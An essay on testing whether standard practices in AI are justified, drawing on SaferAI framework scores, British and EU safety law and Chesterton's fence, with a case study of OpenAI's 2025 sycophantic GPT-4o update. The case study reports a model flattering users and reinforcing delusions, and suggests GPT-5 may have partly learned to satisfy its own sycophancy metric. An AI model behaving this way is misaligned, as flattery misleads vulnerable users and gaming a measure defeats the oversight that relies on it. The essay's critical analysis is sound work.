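AI providers' safety frameworks are the best available evidence of the industry's consensus. In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the frameworks of twelve providers against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any provider had set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept, said what level of capability would make it pause development, or described a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

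The team also calculated that a provider would score 52% if it adopted the best existing practice among the twelve frameworks for each criterion.

That figure fits the two parts of Hand's opinion. A provider at 35% could improve by 17 percentage points just by copying its competitors' measures. If someone was hurt because it left one out, a court could say that the competitor was right and the provider "too slack", as Hand said of the tug owners without radios. A court could demand measures in the remaining 48% only if it found that the whole industry had lagged.

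The scores depend on which criteria SaferAI chose. They also measure companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, and some companies have rewritten their frameworks since. A low score would not make a provider negligent. A court would want to know whether the missing measure was affordable and would have prevented the injury. It could ask the captains who had turned back about a radio on a tug, but there may be no comparable witnesses for a safety measure that no AI company has tried.

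## How to test whether a standard practice is justified

Anyone who has to judge a standard practice, such as a regulator, a customer or the company that follows it, can work through six questions:

1. Which conclusion does the practice's popularity have to support?
2. Did the companies that adopted it choose independently?
3. If it failed, who would notice, and how soon?
4. Do the people who choose it bear the harm it does?
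5. Has anyone compared it with an alternative?
6. Do the conditions that made it work still hold?

The test starts with what the company concludes from the practice being standard, because that determines how much the other questions matter. A critic needs the whole list mainly when the company cites the practice's popularity as evidence that it works. If the company uses popularity as an excuse, the argument depends more on what it would lose by holding back, and if it treats popularity as permission, the argument depends more on whether the people affected consented.

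To check whether companies adopted a practice independently, a reviewer can ask the company which of its competitors tested the practice themselves, and look for a common origin, such as one influential paper. A practice that everyone copied may still be right, so the reviewer should continue the review even if she finds a common origin.

Some failures are much easier to see than others. A bad setting that crashes a training run is obvious within hours to the engineers who chose it. If a model gives slightly wrong advice about drug doses, a hospital might notice months later and have no easy way to tell the developer. If spies copy a model because its security is weak, nobody may ever find out. A year without complaints is therefore good evidence that the training setting works, but almost no evidence that the security is adequate.

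People who see a failure may still not act on it if it harms someone else, so a company has more reason to fix the training setting than to fix a model whose mistakes harm only strangers.

Even if its users would notice and suffer from its failures, a practice may be worse than an alternative they haven't tried. A comparison can settle this if both options get equal care, as in the AdamW retest, and if it measures what people ultimately want. Because CAST counted deaths, not just extra heartbeats, it revealed that the heart-rhythm drugs were harmful.

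Evidence that a practice works also goes out of date. Suppose a company found in 2023 that it could catch most of its chatbot's problems by having an employee read a sample of conversations. By 2026 its models are sending emails and spending money on customers' behalf. The 2023 result covered only conversations, so it doesn't show that the same check would catch most problems with these new tasks.

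A practice can do badly on several of these questions and still be the right one, so the answers can't be added up into a score. But a company that uses such a practice needs some other evidence for it.

### Good practice in British safety law

Safety regulators have long had to decide when an industry's standard practice is good enough. British employers must generally reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". *ALARP "at a glance"*, an introduction for new staff at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains that this means weighing a risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. An employer can leave out a precaution only if these would be grossly out of proportion to the risk. In most cases, inspectors don't have to do this weighing from scratch because they can check whether the employer follows existing good practice.

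HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases and the use of good practice* (2003) defines good practice as standards for controlling risk that HSE has judged to satisfy the law when an employer applies them properly to a relevant case. Most come from official codes, HSE's own guidance or standards bodies. But an industry's unwritten standard practice can also qualify if it is well defined and established, and HSE is satisfied that it:

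- takes account of the risks to individuals and society, the costs and benefits, and how feasible and effective the controls are
- relies as far as possible on removing hazards or controlling them at source, and as little as possible on procedures and protective equipment
- has a clear scope, so that people know when it applies
- is specific enough for someone to check.

Someone who prefers to control hazards at source would choose a guard on a saw over a sign telling workers to keep their fingers clear. Similarly, an AI developer might not give an agent access to a bank account, instead of telling it not to spend money.

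An employer who follows relevant good practice may have done all that the law requires. An employer who prefers another method has to assure HSE that the risks are no greater. HSE also expects good practice to change as technology improves, controls become cheaper or people learn more about the hazard, so an employer can't rely indefinitely on what was acceptable when the factory opened.

The doctrine is more demanding when one event could harm many people and existing good practice doesn't fully cover the situation. The employer must then review how accidents could happen, follow whatever good practice applies, and look for further ways to reduce the risk. It must adopt those that are reasonably practicable, even if nobody else in the industry has. When the consequences could be severe, HSE also gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that a failure is unlikely.

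For some major hazards, there may be no good practice to follow. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which covers industries such as chemicals, warns that most guidance for onshore industries does not deal adequately with risks to the public. This would make sense if the people who developed it were thinking mainly about their own workers.

HSE wrote these rules for workplaces, but if a regulator applied the same reasoning to an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon, matching competitors' safeguards would not be enough. The developer would have to show that it had looked for better safeguards and had good reasons for leaving any out.

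### The three routes in European railway law

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) offers a more formal version of the same idea. A company that wants to make a significant change to a railway, such as installing new signals, must identify the hazards and show that the risk from each is acceptable. It can do this in three ways:

| Route | Main conditions |
|---|---|
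| Follow a code of practice | The railway industry widely recognises the code, or an independent assessor accepts the case for it; it is relevant to the hazard; assessors can see it on request |
| Compare with a reference system | The system has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today; it has similar functions and connections to other systems; it runs in similar operating and environmental conditions |
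| Estimate the risk explicitly | The method correctly reflects the system in all its modes of operation; minor changes in the assumptions don't lead to significantly different safety requirements; the limit on acceptable risk comes from EU law or official national rules |

"Everyone does it" is not on the list, and the closest option is a code of practice. *Code of practice*, from the EU's railway agency (ERA), defines this as a written set of rules that can control one or more specific hazards. An unwritten habit might satisfy HSE, but it would not meet this definition.

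A company that points to a similar system also has to show that the two systems are similar enough. Suppose a braking system has worked for ten years on a flat railway line and a company wants to use it in the mountains. Because the operating conditions differ, the company would have to show that the brakes will be at least as safe there. An old system that regulators tolerate but would no longer approve can't serve as a reference.

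Explicit estimation can be very demanding. If a technical function's failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has demonstrated that the failure happens no more than once in a billion operating hours. Establishing this with 95% confidence from operating experience alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers therefore have to rely heavily on analysing the design, for instance by showing that several separate parts would have to fail together. Nobody can yet analyse a large language model this way, so a developer that gave a similar figure for its model would have little to support it.

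Only significant changes have to go through this process. To decide whether a change is significant, the company considers the change's worst credible consequence, its novelty, its complexity, and how easily the company could monitor and reverse it. Novelty includes what is new to the company as well as to the industry, so a practice that is standard elsewhere can still count as novel. The company must also consider recent changes that seemed too small to matter by themselves, which could catch a gradual decline like the one in NASA's treatment of the O-rings.

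### Who has to prove what

Under both systems, a company that follows an accepted practice gets the benefit of a presumption, but only if someone has checked the practice first. A company that departs from the practice has to justify doing so. In a British criminal case, an employer generally has to prove any claim that it could not reasonably have done more, which HSE calls a reverse burden. The rule makes sense because the employer usually knows far more than the prosecutor about its own equipment and costs.

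Under the railway rules, the company has to make its case first, and an independent assessor examines its work. A national safety authority then can't normally demand extra checks unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, by contrast, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

A similar division would suit AI, where developers have most of the evidence. But a critic should at least say what might go wrong, because no company can rule out every conceivable danger.

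The strength of the proof should depend on the stakes. Suppose a practice gains G if it is sound and loses L if it isn't. It is worth following only if the chance that it is unsound is below

G / (G + L)

A company that would gain 10 if a practice is sound and lose 10 if it is unsound could reasonably go ahead on slightly better than even odds. If the possible loss is 990, the chance that the practice is unsound has to be below 1%. Being 86% sure of a practice because it is widespread, as in an earlier example, is more than enough for the first gamble but far short of the 99% needed for the second.

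### Chesterton's fence

Critics who want to abolish a standard practice are often told to remember Chesterton's fence. In "The Drift from Domesticity", an essay in *The Thing* (1929), the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a fence or gate across a road. One reformer says, "I don't see the use of this; let us clear it away." A more intelligent reformer refuses to let him and tells him to go away and think. When the first reformer can come back and say that he does see the use of it, the second may allow him to destroy it.

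People often quote a shorter version, which forbids taking down a fence until you know why it was put up. John F. Kennedy attributed these words to Chesterton in a 1945 notebook, according to the Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down*. The short version leaves out that the reformer may eventually win the argument. In a later passage, reproduced in Muehlenberg's *On Chesterton's Fence* (2022), Chesterton accepts that someone who has studied an institution may find that its purposes were bad, have become bad or "are no longer served".

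So the principle requires a reformer to investigate the fence, but not to keep it. It also doesn't show that the fence is useful. Chesterton argued only that there was probably a reason for the fence, since someone must have built it on purpose.

That assumption is less safe for standard practices, which can spread without anyone choosing them for a good reason. If an engineer traces a training setting back through a dozen projects and finds that the first team picked it arbitrarily, she has done what Chesterton asked and can replace it. Simply failing to find a reason is different, because a practice can protect people who can't explain it, as the Tukanoans' manioc recipe did.

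The principle also applies to a company that wants to drop a safeguard. A safety test that has never found a problem may still be useful, like a smoke alarm in a house that has never had a fire. The company should find out what the test was for before deciding it no longer needs it.

### Why reversibility matters

If a practice is easy to restore, stopping it for a week may teach more than researching why it began. Programmers do something similar when they delete an unexplained file from a copy of a program and check whether everything still works. They don't need to know why someone wrote the file, but they do need checks that would reveal what it did.

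Dropping a safety check on trial is less risky if the company can quickly restore it, because the company can then act on what it learns. Suppose dropping a check would save 1 unit a week, but there is a 20% chance that the check prevents losses of 10 units a week. If the company would notice those losses within a week and restore the check, dropping it would gain about 40 units over a year on average. If the company could not restore the check until the end of the year, dropping it would lose 52 units on average.

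The company must be able to see and repair the harm, as well as restore the check. A developer can withdraw a model that it keeps on its own servers, but it can't recall copies of a model whose parameters it has published for anyone to download. Even withdrawing a model won't undo bad advice that someone has already followed. A decision can also become harder to reverse as people build their work or habits around it.

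### When a test is worth its cost

A company that doubts a practice can work out roughly whether to test it. If p is the probability that the practice is unsound, L is the loss the company would avoid by finding out and stopping, and C is the cost of the test, then

expected gain from testing = p × L − C

If there is a 20% chance that the practice is unsound, the avoidable loss is 50, and a test that reliably shows whether the practice is sound costs 2, the expected gain from testing is 0.2 × 50 − 2 = 8. Testing is worthwhile if the chance exceeds 2/50, or 4%. A company can therefore have good reason to test a practice that it thinks is almost certainly fine.

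If the company's experts put the chance anywhere between 10% and 40%, the expected gain is between 3 and 18, so the company can run the test without agreeing on a precise probability. But the formula applies only if the company would otherwise keep the practice and would drop it after a bad result. If managers will keep the practice whatever the result, the expected gain is -2.

Real tests also make mistakes. Suppose this one catches only 60% of unsound practices, and wrongly condemns 10% of sound ones at a cost of 15 each time. The expected gain is then

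0.2 × 0.6 × 50 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 15 − 2 = 2.8

The test is still worthwhile, but much less so. A test that would miss the problem entirely would only cost money and perhaps give the company false confidence.

A test can be worth running for society but not for the company. If the company would bear only 5 of the 50, its expected gain from the test is 0.2 × 5 − 2 = −1, so it would rationally skip a test that is worth 8 to society. This is one reason for regulators to require or pay for such tests, especially when the danger falls mainly on people outside the company.

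### How OpenAI approved a flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled people's anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

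OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a fuller account from 2 May, describes the checks that an update had to pass:

- **Offline evaluations** scored the model on fixed sets of tasks, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality.
- **Spot checks**, which staff called "vibe checks", had experienced employees talk to the model and judge how it behaved.
- **Safety evaluations** looked mostly for help that the model might give to malicious users, and for bad answers on subjects like suicide.
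- **A/B tests** gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were reason enough to hold back the update. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

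Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the *New York Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss the problem (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

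The trouble probably came from several changes that had each looked beneficial. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding responses that score well on various measures, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is in effect an example of Chesterton's fence, because OpenAI weakened a safeguard without realising what it was for.

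Users complained almost immediately. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night the company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

### The six questions applied to the update

The practice in question is approving an update because offline evaluations and user trials look good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call A/B testing "standard industry practice". OpenAI did not defend itself by saying so, but the case shows how far the practice could be trusted.

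OpenAI treated the A/B test results as evidence that the update was good for its users, but they only supported the conclusion that users liked it. If OpenAI had written down both claims before the release, it might have noticed the difference.

Internet companies have used A/B testing for decades, and many must have found for themselves that it helps them predict what people will click on or buy. Its popularity is therefore good evidence that it measures what people choose, but not much evidence that it can show whether a chatbot's advice will be good for them.

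OpenAI's process was weakest at detecting failures. People often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model can get better ratings and more use, and the A/B test would have counted the failure as a success. Rare harms would also have been almost invisible. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a trial of 10,000 people, that would be about seven, and they might have been among the model's most enthusiastic users.

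The expert testers were better placed to notice, and they did. OpenAI had also had a hint earlier, in March, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. But the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

The people who approved the update did not bear its worst risks, which fell on vulnerable users and their families. OpenAI also had something to lose, since the update embarrassed it and it now faces many lawsuits over ChatGPT's behaviour. Eight American states allege that ChatGPT's agreeable design reinforces delusions and encourages dangerous behaviour, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety and mental health risks*. But these consequences were uncertain and came later, while the trial had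 already shown an increase in use.

OpenAI had compared the update with an alternative, which many companies don't do for a standard practice. But the comparison failed because it measured only approval.

Conditions had also changed. OpenAI said that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A thumbs-up is a fairly good guide to whether code works, but a much worse guide to whether someone was right to cut off their family.

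Testing for sycophancy was possible, since Anthropic had developed a test in 2022, and OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged the behaviour. Suppose the testers' unease implied a 20% chance of a serious problem, and the losses were the same as in the earlier example. Delaying the release to run a reliable test would then have had an expected gain of 8. These numbers are invented, but with the same losses, the delay would have been worthwhile at any chance above 4%.

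Hindsight makes this look easier than it was. If the testers had felt uneasy about every previous update, including the good ones, their unease would have been weak evidence. OpenAI could have estimated how strong the evidence was by recording the testers' objections and how each update turned out.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to spot checks and improve its A/B tests. It also said it would treat issues like deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics looked good. Expert testers then no longer had to produce a measurement before their doubts could stop an update.

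Restoring the earlier version helped less than it seemed to. Altman said publicly that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. The company kept that version partly because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. Under the railway rules, a month-old version that had already caused concern would have been a poor reference system, because nobody had shown that it was acceptably safe.

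OpenAI later trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic and measured the results, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). On an offline test where lower scores are better, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so GPT-5 may have partly learned to satisfy the company's own measure. The scores show that OpenAI now tests for sycophancy, but not that a bad result would stop a launch.

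The commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o by then, and their protests led OpenAI to keep it for paying customers instead of retiring it when GPT-5 came out, as planned. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*, a Greek summary of a TechCrunch report. Only 0.1% of customers still used it, but that was about 800,000 people. OpenAI had reversed the April update in about a day, but took about six months to retire the model after releasing its replacement.

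### What later tests found

Outside researchers have also found large improvements since GPT-4o. *DelusionEval* (2026) measured how often chatbots behaved in ways linked to delusions. One such behaviour, labelled "grand significance", appeared at a rate of 45.1% for GPT-4o and 6.7% for GPT-5.4. The improvement is smaller, but still large, when measured from the older GPT-4 Turbo, which had a rate of 23.6%.

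*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) gave five models the same long, increasingly delusional conversation. GPT-4o was in the riskier group, along with Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, so the problem was not confined to OpenAI. These studies can't measure the April update itself, because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

The same caution applies to reports of serious harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes a later *Wall Street Journal* report that linked long conversations with GPT-4o to at least seven suicides. The reports don't establish that the chatbot caused each death. The April update was fully available for only a few days, so they are better evidence about the risks of GPT-4o in general than about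 that release.

Milder sycophancy is still common. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave more considerations supporting a user's position than opposing it, with no significant trend since 2024. A model can stop endorsing delusions and still be too encouraging about ordinary decisions, so this finding is consistent with the improvement on delusions. Milder sycophancy may also do less harm, since even chatbots designed to be more sycophantic did not polarise people's choices in the study.

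Reducing sycophancy can also make models too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models and found that they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Telling them to prioritise accuracy reduced the sycophancy, but made all eight fail a test of appropriate warmth more often. The failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company that blocked releases only for sycophancy could therefore approve a model that responds coldly to distressed people.

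These tests also have a weakness in that researchers usually run them through an API, a connection meant for software, because it is easy to automate. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit from April 2026, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, some through the API and some through the ordinary ChatGPT interface. In the ChatGPT interface, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less. But results from the API and the interface differed considerably, so a developer that reports a low sycophancy score should say whether it tested the product its customers use.
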